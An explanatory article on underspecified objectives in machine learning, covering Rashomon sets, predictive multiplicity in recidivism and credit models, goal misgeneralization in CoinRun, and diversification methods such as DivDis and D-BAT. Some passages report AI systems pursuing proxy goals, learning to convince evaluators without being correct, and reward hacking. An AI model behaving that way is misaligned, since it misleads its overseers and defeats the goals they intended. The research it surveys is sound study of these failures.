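# Keeping several readings of an underspecified objective and choosing between them later

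## When is an objective underspecified?

An objective is underspecified when the data, reward or wording that defines it fits several goals that call for different behaviour in some new situation. This is common in machine learning because developers convey what they want through a finite number of labelled examples, rewards or instructions. An ordinary training run produces a single model with no record of the other goals that would have fitted. Some methods instead keep several of these goals and choose between them when more information arrives.

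The usual illustration is a classifier that sorts photographs of cows from those of camels. Suppose that every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background would both get every training label right. But given a photograph of a cow in a desert, the first rule would answer "cow" and the second "camel". Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) posed the example in *Invariant Risk Minimization* as a thought experiment in which most of the cows stood in pastures. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) used the stricter version in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, where both rules fit the training data perfectly.

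Each of the two rules is a candidate reading, a goal or labelling rule that fits everything specified so far. The intended reading is the one the developer wants. The cow in the desert is a distinguishing case, an input on which the candidate readings give different outputs.

Real classifiers fail in a similar way. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image tagger photographs of cows. It correctly labelled a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for cows on a beach did not include "cow". They then trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras and tested it on the same species at new camera sites. The error rate rose from 19% at familiar sites to 41% at new ones. Background probably explains only part of this increase, since lighting and camera type also varied between sites. Cropping each picture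 to the animal reduced the error rate to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones, which is still more than twice as high.

### The near-optimal set

Let F be the class of rules that a learner can represent, for example every setting of the weights in one neural network. Let L(f) be the expected error of rule f on the training distribution, the population from which the training examples come. For a small tolerance ε ≥ 0, Lee and colleagues define the near-optimal set as

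F^ε = {f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε}.

Statisticians call such a set a Rashomon set. Some measure the tolerance from the error of the best available model instead of from zero, which makes more sense when the labels are noisy and no rule comes close to perfect.

Developers can't choose between members of F^ε the way they normally choose between models, by testing them on held-out data (examples set aside from training). Held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so they estimate L(f), which is already low for every member of the set. If L is the share of wrong labels, two members can disagree on at most 2ε of the examples, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. In the cow and camel case, ε can be zero, and the models would then tie on held-out photographs however many were added. With ε slightly above zero, the scores may differ a little, but a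 few odd or mislabelled pictures can decide which model scores higher, so the higher score is poor evidence of the intended reading.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, also conclude that, without further assumptions, a developer cannot use accuracy on the training distribution to determine which model will do well on a different one. They define the underspecification gap as the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to perform the task as desired. No general preference for one kind of feature would close this gap, because shape is the right feature for labelling birds, while colour or texture may be better for traffic signs and medical scans.

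### Distribution shift and spurious correlation

A tie in training does no harm as long as the system only encounters situations like those it trained on. It can cause harm under distribution shift, when later situations differ from those seen in training. In the simplest kind of shift, the groups stay the same and only their proportions change. The cow and camel world has four groups (cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass, camels on sand), and the training set contains two of them.

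Lee and colleagues describe how many chest X-rays of patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can reach high accuracy by detecting the drain, but it then does worse on patients who have not yet been treated, for whom a diagnosis is most useful.

Background and drain are spurious features, meaning that they predict the label in training for reasons that need not hold later. How badly they underspecify the objective depends on how closely they track the label. A spurious correlation is complete if the unintended feature predicts every training label, so that the labels provide no evidence against using it, and incomplete if there are exceptions. Arjovsky and colleagues imagined two sets of photographs from different countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in the first and 90% in the second. Their method looks for features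 whose relation to the label stays the same in every such environment, and the shift from 80% to 90% shows that grass is not one of them. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) argues that the first set alone is enough to rule out grass, since a feature missing from a fifth of the cow pictures cannot be what "cow" means. The paper also acknowledges that, under so strict a standard, a learner might start to discard the cow's own features too if some pictures labelled "cow" contain no cow.

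Both arguments need exceptions to the spurious correlation. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) spells out that the invariance method works only if the spurious correlation varies across environments while the real relation stays the same. If every cow in every country stands on grass, the method can't distinguish the animal from the background.

The line between complete and incomplete objectives is also not sharp, because it depends on the tolerance ε. A background rule that fails on 20% of the training pictures falls outside F^ε for any reasonable ε, but one that fails on only 0.5% falls inside when ε is 1%.

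### Why ordinary training settles on one reading

Neural networks trained in the standard way tend to pick simple rules from the near-optimal set, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues studied it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify perfectly using that feature. In one experiment, images of the first class showed a handwritten zero above a car, and images of the second showed a handwritten one above a truck, so digit and vehicle each predicted the label completely. To find out which part a trained network relied on, they shuffled one part across the test images. Shuffling the digits reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles barely changed it. On synthetic data, the networks relied on the simplest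 feature even when it predicted the label less well than the complex ones.

More data sometimes cures this. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as a learner that seeks the shortest description of its training labels. The cost of a rule is C + N·D, where C is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A simple spurious rule has a low C and a higher D. Setting the two totals equal shows that the robust rule wins once

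N > (C_robust − C_spurious) / (D_spurious − D_robust).

In tests on coloured handwritten digits, the dataset sizes at which trained networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. The model is idealised, since real networks shift gradually and mix features, but it is useful for understanding the complete case, where the spurious rule predicts as well as the robust one. The denominator is then zero, so no amount of the same data will cause the switch.

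The alternative is to keep every rule that fits the training examples. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described an algorithm that represents all these rules and eliminates any that conflict with a new example. He applied it to a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. As *Generalizing Version Spaces* later pointed out, the approach considered only rules that strictly agreed with the data, so one mislabelled example could permanently remove the intended rule. The tolerance ε in the near-optimal set relaxes the requirement of strict agreement.

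The idea entered AI safety under the name "inductive ambiguity identification". In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) took the name from an earlier agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. They illustrated it with a parable about an army classifier that appeared to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and the American ones on a cloudy day. They wanted a classifier that would recognise that its training photographs showed no Soviet tanks under cloud and ask the user about it. They acknowledged that this was far off, because the methods with the strongest guarantees worked efficiently only for simple classes of rules and assumed that one rule in the starting set was correct.

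### From labels to goals

The same structure appears when a system learns to act. In reinforcement learning an agent moves through states s by taking actions a, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step from s to the next state s′. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return,

V^R(π) = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})],

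where t counts the steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. A candidate reading is now a reward function, and two of them fit equally well if the same behaviour earns the most under both throughout training.

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore lead to the same behaviour on every training level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. They noted that a third reading, "go to the tall wall", would also fit,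 so there may be more readings than the two that people think of first.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes the parallel with the near-optimal set exact. "Go right" is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that calls for the same behaviour as the intended one in most or all training situations. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal there for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, and distinguishing if some proxy-optimal policy falls short on the intended goal by more than a constant C. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share after deployment, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In practice, training stops at a policy whose return is within some ε of the best. The paper proves that if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the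 proxy after deployment and loses more than βC of the intended return. Training may therefore fail to rule out "go right" even if it includes a few levels with the coin elsewhere. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and whether training finds it depends on biases like the one towards simple rules.

Goal misgeneralization is the name for what happens when it does: the system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues turn this into two conditions on a policy in the new environment. Its reward must be low, and its behaviour must look goal-directed. For the second condition they compare two probabilities of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that the policy produces:

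p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

The probability p_agt averages over reward functions R, weighted by a prior η, and measures how likely an agent pursuing some goal would be to behave this way. The probability p_dev does the same for "devices" d, which are fixed policies with no goal behind them. Goal misgeneralization requires p_agt to exceed p_dev on average. An agent that gets stuck against an obstacle fails that test, so its failure is one of capability. The sums are hard to compute for large systems, and Langosco and colleagues computed them only in a small grid world. For CoinRun, they inferred the goal from behaviour.

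*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a looser definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. The model must have the capabilities needed for the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour there must fit some other goal and not the intended one. Neither definition requires the system to represent a goal explicitly.

For some pairs of goals, no feedback on behaviour can ensure that a system learns the intended one. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider a system that answers questions, including some about facts its developers cannot observe. "Report what you believe" and "report what the evaluators would judge true" produce the same answers wherever the evaluators judge correctly. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can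 guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct, though such training may still produce one.

### Data, words and people

In all these cases, the data is ambiguous because the developer has one goal in mind but the examples or rewards fit others too. Wording can also be ambiguous. A user who asks an assistant to set up a "biweekly" meeting may mean twice a week or every two weeks, and both are correct English. Ambiguous wording is often easier to resolve than ambiguous data, because the speaker usually knows which meaning they intended and can say so when asked.

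The problem is harder when people want different things. Suppose two flatmates share a heating system, and one asks for 18 degrees and the other for 22. Both requests are clear, so asking what either flatmate means will not settle the temperature. Somebody has to decide how to weigh the two wishes, and until then there is no single intended reading to find. Disagreement can also be mixed with other sources of underspecification. Preference data pooled from many raters may look like noisy evidence about one goal when the raters disagree.

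### Underspecified or wrong

All three differ from an objective that is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates goal misspecification, in which the goal that a developer or user gives is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, from goal misgeneralization, in which a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. Under a wrong objective, some unintended reading scores better than the intended one, which may fall out of the near-optimal set. An underspecified objective keeps the intended reading in that set, along with other readings.

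An objective with the same two readings can be underspecified in one setting and wrong in another. For example, the readings might be "give correct answers" and "give answers that evaluators accept". The safety report describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were correct, but did not make them correct more often. Evaluators who accept wrong answers reward the second reading more than the first, so the objective is wrong. In the setting of Friedl and colleagues, the evaluators make no mistakes during training, so both readings earn full marks and the objective is underspecified. Keeping several readings can help in that case. When evaluators make mistakes, a learner that keeps only the best-scoring readings may drop the intended one before it chooses between them.

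## How much do equally accurate models disagree?

Two models can make the same number of mistakes but on different people. When models of nearly equal accuracy give different predictions for the same case, researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Because developers can measure it, they may be tempted to use it as a test for an underspecified objective. They would train several models and treat the cases where the predictions conflict as the ones where the data left the goal open.

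In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman drew attention to how different models can fit the same data equally well. He named this effect after *Rashomon*, the Akira Kurosawa film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. Breiman worried that if such models point to different causes, a researcher has little reason to believe the one they happened to fit. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) examined predictions rather than explanations, because lenders and courts had begun to use such models in decisions about people. One model might reject a loan applicant whom another, equally accurate model would accept.

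### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues start from a baseline model h₀, the one a developer would normally deploy. They compare it with every competitor h whose error on the n training cases is at most ε higher, which is the near-optimal set with the tolerance measured from the best model. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one competitor contradicts the baseline:

α = (1/n) Σ_i max_h 1[h(x_i) ≠ h₀(x_i)].

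Discrepancy is the largest share that any single competitor contradicts:

δ = max_h (1/n) Σ_i 1[h(x_i) ≠ h₀(x_i)].

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two models disagree on case i and 0 if they agree. The first formula can use a different competitor for each case, while the second must use the same competitor for all cases, so discrepancy can never exceed ambiguity.

Suppose a bank uses a baseline model to decide on ten loan applicants, and three competing models are equally accurate. The first competitor reverses the baseline's decision on applicants 1 and 2, the second on applicant 3, and the third on applicants 2 and 4. Together they reverse the decisions for four applicants, so ambiguity is 40%. None reverses more than two, so discrepancy is 20%. Switching models would change at most two decisions, but four applicants could point to an equally accurate model that would have decided differently.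 Discrepancy also depends on which model is the baseline. If the bank had deployed the second competitor, the first would disagree with it on applicants 1, 2 and 3, and discrepancy would be 30%. Ambiguity would still be 40%, because the models disagree on the same four applicants whichever one is deployed.

Two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so discrepancy cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, 2R(h₀) + ε, where R(h₀) is the baseline's error. This limit is very low if the baseline is almost perfect, but it is at least two thirds if the baseline is wrong a third of the time, as is common when predicting whether someone will commit another crime.

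Marx and colleagues measured both quantities on eight American datasets of this kind. For each person, they used an exact optimisation method to find the most accurate linear classifier that gave that person a different prediction from the baseline. The person counted towards ambiguity if that classifier's error was within the tolerance. On a dataset of 5,380 records named after COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that American courts use, the baseline was wrong on 32.7% of the training cases. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%, well below the 66% that the limit above allows. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the data on violent reoffending, near-optimal models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people.

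A developer who reports only ambiguity or only discrepancy can miss a problem. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to models that estimate risk, and counts a conflict when the estimate differs between models by at least 20 percentage points. Of its three datasets, the rearrest dataset had the highest discrepancy, at 5.4%. The sleep apnoea dataset had the lowest discrepancy, at 1.2%, but the highest ambiguity.

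### Repeating the same training run

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that the problem also affects deep learning and gets worse under distribution shift. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

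More pre-training did not reliably reduce this variation. The team repeated the test with 30 copies of a larger network pre-trained on 300 million other images. The standard deviation on pixelated pictures fell to 0.8 points, but on low-contrast pictures it rose from 0.8 to 1.9.

D'Amour and colleagues used this variation to distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which a spurious feature is so predictive in the training data that the most accurate model has to use it. Under structural failure, identically trained models should all show the same defect. If they fail to different degrees, the data did not determine their behavior. But a defect shared by every copy is not necessarily structural. In the experiment with digits and vehicles, networks could have fit the data using either feature, but they relied on the digit because it was simpler.

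### Measurements from 2026

Recent studies suggest that disagreement depends heavily on which models researchers compare. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied Catalonia's prison system, which has used a risk-scoring tool since 2009. They used records of 17,542 releases to build simple scoring models that add up whole-number points, and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. They found 78 models within 1% of the best training score. Two models drawn at random from these agreed on 91% of the test cases.

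They also derived the lowest average agreement possible for a pool of a given size and error rate. For 78 models that are each wrong on 35% of cases, roughly the error rate of their initial scoring systems on the test set, this minimum is about 54%. The observed agreement is much higher because the models mostly made the same mistakes. The models disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the cut-off, even though they gave quite different weights to the same features.

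This looks far milder than the COMPAS result partly because the two results use different measures. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of the cases, so at least one differed from the rest on the other 30% or so. With two labels, that share is the ambiguity, whichever model in the pool is the baseline. The fair comparison is therefore about 30% for the Catalan models against 44% for COMPAS. The Catalan models also had to have similar error rates across groups, and progress in rehabilitation could not raise a person's score. Singh and Castillo suggest that these conditions reduced disagreement by excluding some models. They also sampled the near-optimal set, while Marx and colleagues searched all of it.

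In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied which random choices in training cause the disagreement. They trained pools of 100 neural networks on five datasets. In some pools only the starting weights varied, in others only the order of the training examples, and in others only dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On the three datasets of numerical features, varying the starting weights tended to leave the fewest models within tolerance, but those models disagreed the most. The number of near-optimal models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree. Ambiguity also varied by task, reaching about 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but usually staying under 20% on pictures of clothing.

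A developer may need to train only a few hundred models to get a decent estimate of how much equally accurate models disagree. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary training with a complete enumeration on the COMPAS dataset. An algorithm that lists every near-optimal decision tree of a simple kind found more than two million, with an ambiguity of 0.52. A pool of 500 ordinarily trained trees had an ambiguity of 0.48.

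The pool also has to vary in the right way. Marx and colleagues tried a method that needed less computation, fitting 1,100 models that differed only in how strongly they penalised large weights. It gave an ambiguity of 10%, compared with 44% from the exact method. Frohnapfel and colleagues also retrained models on random resamples of the data, and their tests on employment records suggest that this matters a lot. Trees that were all trained on the same sample revealed the fewest conflicts, even with different settings and seeds. The two COMPAS results can be compared only roughly because they used different kinds of model. In either case, a small pool can show that a conflict exists, but finding none doesn't rule one out.

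Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, report a similar result for fine-tuned language models. They used disagreement between the models and each model's sensitivity to small input changes to decide which cases to send to a human expert. Fairly small groups of models closely matched the full set's decisions.

### Removing the disagreement

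One response is to edit the models until they agree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes three ways to do this for models that output probabilities, all using a validation set of held-out labelled cases.

- **Outlier correction** looks for cases whose label strongly contradicts the models' average prediction. It flips such labels in the training set, replaces them with the average prediction in the validation set, and can then retrain the models.
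- **Local patching** takes a new case and finds the most similar validation cases. If a model's errors on these run mostly in one direction, the method shifts its prediction the other way, provided that the shift does not increase the error on those neighbours.
- **Pairwise reconciliation** takes the two models that differ most and finds the validation cases where one gives a clearly higher probability than the other. It then corrects whichever model fits the labels worse on those cases.

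The reconciliation step builds on an argument by Roth and colleagues (2023): if two models differ substantially over a whole region of cases, at least one of them must be inaccurate there, and labels from that region can show which. Haghighat and colleagues shift the worse model's predictions by

z = λ(ȳ − f̄) + (1 − λ)(c̄ − f̄),

where ȳ is the average label in the region, f̄ is the model's average prediction, c̄ is the average prediction of all the models before any editing, and λ sets the balance between the two corrections. Suppose the model predicts 0.70 on average, the labels average 0.50, the models together average 0.60, and λ is one half. The shift is then −0.15. The method keeps it only if it reduces the model's squared error by a set amount, and then applies the same shift to new cases on which the two models differ in the same direction.

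Haghighat and colleagues tested this with 25 models on each of four datasets, counting how often two models' probabilities differed by more than 0.05. Pairwise reconciliation reduced the frequency of these disagreements by 91% to 99.8%, compared with 19% to 40% for local patching alone. Its accuracy was between 0.7% lower and 2.6% higher than that of averaging the models. Reconciliation did little about errors that all the models shared, since it only acts where they differ.

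This is a good response when everyone agrees on what the models should predict and there are labels for the cases where the models disagree. For example, a lender who wants the probability of default doesn't need 25 different estimates if repayment records show which ones are inaccurate.

It is a poor response when the models have learned different candidate readings. In the cow and camel case, the validation photographs show no cows on sand, so they provide no labels for deciding between the animal rule and the background rule on such pictures. Pulling predictions towards the average also favours whichever reading most of the models learned. Outlier correction could do harm. Suppose the training set contains one correctly labelled cow on sand, and nearly all the models go by the background. Their average prediction for that picture would be "camel", so the method would change the label to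 match, and the training set would lose its only example that distinguishes the two readings.

### Keeping the disagreement visible

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, leave the models as they are and withhold a prediction when the vote is too close. They train n models with different seeds and count the votes for the two most popular labels. They then calculate how likely a split this lopsided would be if both labels were equally common among all the models the training procedure could produce. If that probability is at most 5%, the ensemble returns the winning label. Otherwise, it abstains.

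With five models, even a unanimous vote has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, so the ensemble always abstains. With ten models and two labels, it needs at least nine votes for the same label to make a prediction.

Black and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, mostly from finance and medicine. When single models differed only in their random seed, at least two of them disagreed on 4% to 57% of test cases, depending on the dataset. Selective ensembles of ten or more models never contradicted one another. Ensembles of ten abstained on 3% to 6% of cases in six of the datasets and on 29% in the seventh, a small German credit dataset.

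Selective ensembles are useful when a decision should not depend on a random seed and someone else can handle the cases where the ensemble abstains. But the method guarantees only that when the ensemble answers, it is unlikely to contradict the label that the training procedure produces most often. That label can be wrong. If 95% of training runs learn to rely on the background, the ensemble will usually give the label that the background suggests instead of abstaining.

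When the models disagree, Singh and Castillo give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns. They base this rule on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, which is a value judgment that accuracy scores could not have settled. Compared with their initial scoring systems, the rule reduced the share of non-reoffenders flagged from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%.

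### Does disagreement reveal different goals?

Equally accurate models often disagree for reasons other than an unclear objective. In the German credit data, the goal of predicting credit risk is undisputed, but the dataset is small. Black and colleagues trained models that differed only in which single example they left out, and for 26% of test cases, at least two models gave conflicting predictions. The remedy is more data, since asking the lender what it wants would not help.

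Noise can cause conflicts between models that more data will not remove. Frohnapfel and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which half of the points came from two groups that lay in exactly the same place but had opposite labels, so no model could do better than guess on them. When the team trained each model on a fresh sample, the models split almost evenly on these points. The conflicts in Catalonia probably have a similar source, since they cluster around people whose futures are hard to predict.

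These measurements can miss a real doubt about the objective. "Will this person reoffend?" might mean "will the police arrest them again?" or "will they return to prison under a new sentence?" Several of the American datasets use the first meaning and the Catalan one uses the second. The two outcomes can differ, because arrest does not always lead to conviction and arrest rates often vary between groups. But every model in a pool learns from the same labels, so comparing the models cannot show whether those labels capture what the prison service wants to know.

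Models can also agree on every measured case while following different goals. For example, the animal rule and the background rule have an ambiguity of zero on the training photographs.

Apicella and colleagues found that networks giving the same label often differed in the features that mattered most to the prediction. In the German credit data, Black and colleagues found that two models shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. But they also proved that two classifiers can give the same label to every possible input and still differ almost everywhere in their gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each feature. Many methods for ranking features rely on gradients. A developer who finds that two models rank features differently therefore has a reason to look for a case that distinguishes them, but cannot conclude that they would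 ever behave differently.

Retraining with new seeds may not find such a case either, because it only samples the readings that ordinary training tends to reach. If every run learns the background rule, all the models will label the cow in the desert a camel, so a selective ensemble will not abstain.

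## How can a learner find several readings instead of one?

Three methods published in 2021 and 2022 are designed to find readings that retraining with new seeds misses. They require each model to fit the labelled data but penalize models that are too alike. This approach, called diversification, is meant to produce models that agree on the training examples but differ on new inputs.

### Why ordinary ensembles find one reading

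An ensemble averages its members' predictions or takes a vote, and it can be more accurate than its members if they make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues, who ran the experiment with digits and vehicles, also tested when this happens. They built two datasets in which each input was a list of numbers. In the first, every number predicted the label through an equally complicated pattern. Networks with different starting weights relied on different numbers, and each reached about 75% accuracy. Ensembles of ten improved on this by roughly 20%.

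In the second dataset, every network relied on the one simple number, which allowed at most 75% accuracy, and did not use complicated ones that predicted the label perfectly. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% because their members misclassified the same inputs. New seeds can lead networks to different features that are equally simple, but no network here learned a more complicated one.

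Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) found the same in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, using images made of four parts: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a small photograph of an object. In training, each part predicted the label completely. They trained 32 networks with different seeds, then tested them on images in which only one part still matched the label. The best network scored 99.7% when that part was the digit, but no network scored above about 51% for any other part (guessing would give 50%). The other parts were harder but learnable; the same kind of network reached 89.7%, for example, when only the house number was informative in training. Dropout and three other standard methods for improving generalization left accuracy on all three harder parts below 55%.

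Ensembles can also lack variety when no feature is simpler than the rest. On a small task with three input features, Lee and colleagues found that separately trained models all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three.

Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes, even though they differ in much more than the seed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of results, compared with 13% expected by chance. On another set, they did so 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors.

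*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. The vote missed the correct answer when too many models shared a misconception.

The problem also affects reward models, which learn from human judgments to score a language model's responses. Developers then train the language model to score highly. If the reward model has learned a proxy goal, the language model can earn high scores with bad responses, which researchers call reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because all the members give high scores to many of the same bad responses. Reward models from separate pre-training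 runs varied more than ones that differed only in fine-tuning, but still not enough to eliminate reward hacking.

### How DivDis trains its heads

A head is a small output layer on a shared network. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes reward-model ensembles that save computation by using several linear heads on one network. DivDis ("diversify and disambiguate"), a method from Lee and colleagues, also uses several heads, but trains them to differ so that each can represent its own candidate reading. This training is the first of the method's two stages.

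DivDis needs two sets of data. In the cow and camel case, the first is the labelled training set, which shows cows on grass and camels on sand. The second is a set of unlabelled photographs from the situations the system will face later, including some of cows on sand and camels on grass.

The near-optimal set may contain infinitely many rules, but Lee and colleagues treat two rules as the same if they give the same label to every unlabelled photograph. This makes the search manageable because they can compare finite lists of predictions instead of whole functions.

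At each training step, the network processes one batch of labelled photographs and one batch of unlabelled ones. The loss for N heads f₁, …, f_N has three parts:

Σ_i L_xent(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i L_reg(f_i).

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third parts. L_xent is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is high when a head gives a low probability to the correct label. DivDis computes it on the labelled photographs, so every head has to fit the training data.

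L_MI is the mutual information between the predictions of two heads on the unlabelled photographs. It measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's:

L_MI(f_i, f_j) = Σ_{a,b} p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p_i(a) p_j(b)) ].

Here p(a, b) is the share of photographs for which head i predicts label a and head j predicts label b, while p_i(a) and p_j(b) are the shares for each head separately. DivDis estimates these shares by averaging the heads' probabilities over the batch. If the two predictions are statistically independent, p(a, b) equals p_i(a) p_j(b) and the mutual information is zero.

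Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If one head classifies by animal and another by background, each of the four possible pairs of labels would occur on a quarter of the photographs. Knowing one head's prediction would then not help predict the other's, so their mutual information would be zero. Two heads that both classify by background would always agree, so their mutual information would be one bit, the maximum for two labels.

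The third part, L_reg, prevents an easy way around the penalty. A head that labelled every unlabelled photograph "cow" would have zero mutual information with any other head, since a constant prediction reveals nothing. L_reg therefore compares the share of each label in a head's predictions with an expected share p(y):

L_reg(f_i) = Σ_a p_i(a) log [ p_i(a) / p(a) ].

A developer who expects the new photographs to have about the same balance of labels as the training set can take p(y) from the training set. The value doesn't have to be exact. On a bird-classification task, Lee and colleagues set it to 0.1 and still got close to 80% accuracy on the worst-performing group of images.

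Each training step takes about twice as much time and memory as an ordinary one, mainly because the network processes two batches.

### Why independence and not opposition

Lee and colleagues argue against simply rewarding the heads for giving different labels, because two heads can contradict each other everywhere on the new data while relying on the same feature. For example, a head that labels an unlabelled photograph "camel" whenever the background is grass and "cow" whenever it is sand would disagree with the background head every time, but it would have learned nothing about animals.

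Such a head would still have to label the training photographs correctly. It could do this and reverse its rule only on the unlabelled photographs if some incidental sign, such as image quality, distinguished them from the labelled ones. The mutual information penalty rules this out, at least when the two labels are equally common. Each head's label could always be predicted from the other's, so a reversed copy gets the same one-bit penalty as an exact copy.

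*Diversify and Conquer* (2025) uses the same kind of penalty to detect outliers, which may belong to none of the known classes. It trains heads to make independent predictions on unlabelled data, then treats inputs on which they disagree as outliers.

### The two-dimensional task

Lee and colleagues illustrated the method with points in a square centred on the origin. The labelled points of one class lie in the upper-left quadrant and those of the other in the lower-right. Two rules fit these labels perfectly: "left or right", which is the intended reading, and "upper or lower". The unlabelled points cover all four quadrants, and the rules disagree on those in the upper-right and lower-left.

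Ordinary training finds a diagonal boundary that runs through the two unlabeled quadrants. This boundary separates the training points well but cuts each of those quadrants in half, so it misclassifies a quarter of all the new points.

DivDis starts in much the same way. For about the first 100 steps, both heads learn to fit the labels with similar boundaries, and the mutual information between the heads rises. It then falls as their boundaries diverge, until one is nearly vertical and the other nearly horizontal. DivDis also worked in a harder version, in which noise along the horizontal axis made "left or right" fit the training data less well than "upper or lower".

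With 20 heads, each limited to a straight boundary, the boundaries spread across the whole range of lines that fit the labelled points, including the diagonal. This suggests that enough heads can represent the near-optimal set well in a case this simple, but a large image network could learn a far more varied set of rules.

### D-BAT: training one model after another

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method at the same time, D-BAT ("diversity-by-disagreement training"), in *Agree to Disagree*. It uses separate networks instead of heads on a shared network and rewards disagreement directly.

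D-BAT trains the first model, h₁, in the ordinary way. It then leaves that model unchanged and trains a second, h₂, to minimise

(1/N) [ Σ_{(x,y)} L(h₂(x), y) + α Σ_x̃ A(h₁, h₂, x̃) ],

where N here is the number of examples, L is the usual classification loss on labelled examples (x, y), x̃ is an unlabelled input and α sets the strength of the penalty. For two labels, 0 and 1, the agreement penalty is

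A(h₁, h₂, x̃) = −log [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to each label. The expression in brackets is the chance that the models would disagree if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. Suppose that h₁ gives "cow" a probability of 0.9. If h₂ does too, the chance of disagreement is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If h₂ instead gives "camel" 0.9, the chance rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

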